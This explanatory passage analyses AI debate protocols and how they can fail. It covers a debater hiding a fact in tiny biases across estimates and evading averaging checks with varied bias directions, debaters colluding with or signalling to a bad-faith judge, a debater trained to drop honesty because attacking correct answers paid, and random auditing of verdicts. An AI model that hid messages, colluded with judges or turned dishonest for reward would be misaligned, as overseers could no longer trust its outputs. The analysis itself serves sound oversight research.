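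In one version of doubly-efficient debate, human answers vary and debater B can object to debater A's estimates. The protocol has to tolerate small errors, because estimates based on samples are never exact. A can exploit this tolerance by raising every estimate by a tiny amount Δ if some hidden fact is true and lowering every estimate by Δ if the fact is false.

If Δ is small enough, A's chance of winning against an honest opponent stays within about 1.3 percentage points of its proper value. But the information in the transcript about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until the transcript reveals the fact. In the most stable case the theorem covers, Δ must be below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that limit, Δ²T reaches 1 after about six million steps, none of which would look wrong on its own.

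Holland and colleagues propose letting B also object to the average error over the last W steps. Averaging cancels most of the random error but leaves a constant bias, so the judge can detect biases smaller by a factor of √W. With W = 100, it could detect a bias a tenth as large, but it would have to check 100 estimates against human answers instead of one. The proof covers a bias that always points the same way. A debater could keep the average near zero by varying the direction in a prearranged pattern, and Holland and colleagues don't claim that their check makes transcripts free of hidden information.

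If the judge acts in good faith, such a channel mainly endangers people who rely on the transcript for something besides the verdict. The channel is more serious if the judge is willing to collude, because a debater could use it to identify itself to the judge. Deleting names and paraphrasing speeches would remove some signals, but a debater could still signal by choosing one true argument over another.

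### Can an opponent make up for the judge?

An opponent can make up for some of a judge's limitations. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the same fixed judge gave reliable verdicts for much longer when Bob criticised Alice. Bob could supply a missing fact or point out a faulty step. The judge still had to respond to this help, and the evidence that it did comes from mathematics, where errors are objective. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to recognise plausible but unsound arguments on subjective questions.

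A judge acting in bad faith poses a different problem, because it can understand an objection and still ignore it. Suppose it accepts one kind of false answer whatever the critic says. Then *b* is 100% for those answers, so Alice always earns the full reward for them and Bob always earns nothing. Since Bob's reward doesn't depend on what he writes, he can't learn from it to make better objections.

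To test bad intentions in the debaters, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers and, in some runs with the weaker judge, also told Bob to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion. They did not change the judge's instructions. Training overrode Alice's instructions, and Alice's accuracy recovered to about the same peak as without them. The researchers call this a mild test because a prompt is easier to overcome than a tendency acquired in training.

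The result is reassuring about debaters only because the judge generally rewarded correct answers. The same training pressure made Bob abandon its instructions to be an honest broker, because attacking correct solutions was rewarded more than honesty. A judge that rewarded falsehoods could train an honest debater to tell them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both debaters are trying their hardest to win. They propose starting with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude and training them so that colluding doesn't increase their reward, but the judge's verdicts determine that reward.

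An opponent can still help people catch a dishonest judge. If Bob quotes the sentence in clause 7 that exempts adjustments for inflation and the judge rules for Alice anyway, an auditor can see the mistake in a minute without reading the contract. Suppose auditors check a random 1% of debates and the judge can't tell which ones. A judge that gave 20 corrupt verdicts would have an 82% chance of escaping notice. It would probably need many more to shape a debater's behaviour, and with 500 its chance of escaping notice would fall below 1%.

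This works best early in training. If objections to a certain kind of falsehood never win, Bob will gradually stop raising them and switch to objections that do win. Later transcripts would contain the judge's corrupt verdicts without the objections that would have exposed them. A developer could guard against this by keeping an early copy of Bob and asking it to criticise a sample of later solutions for the auditors.
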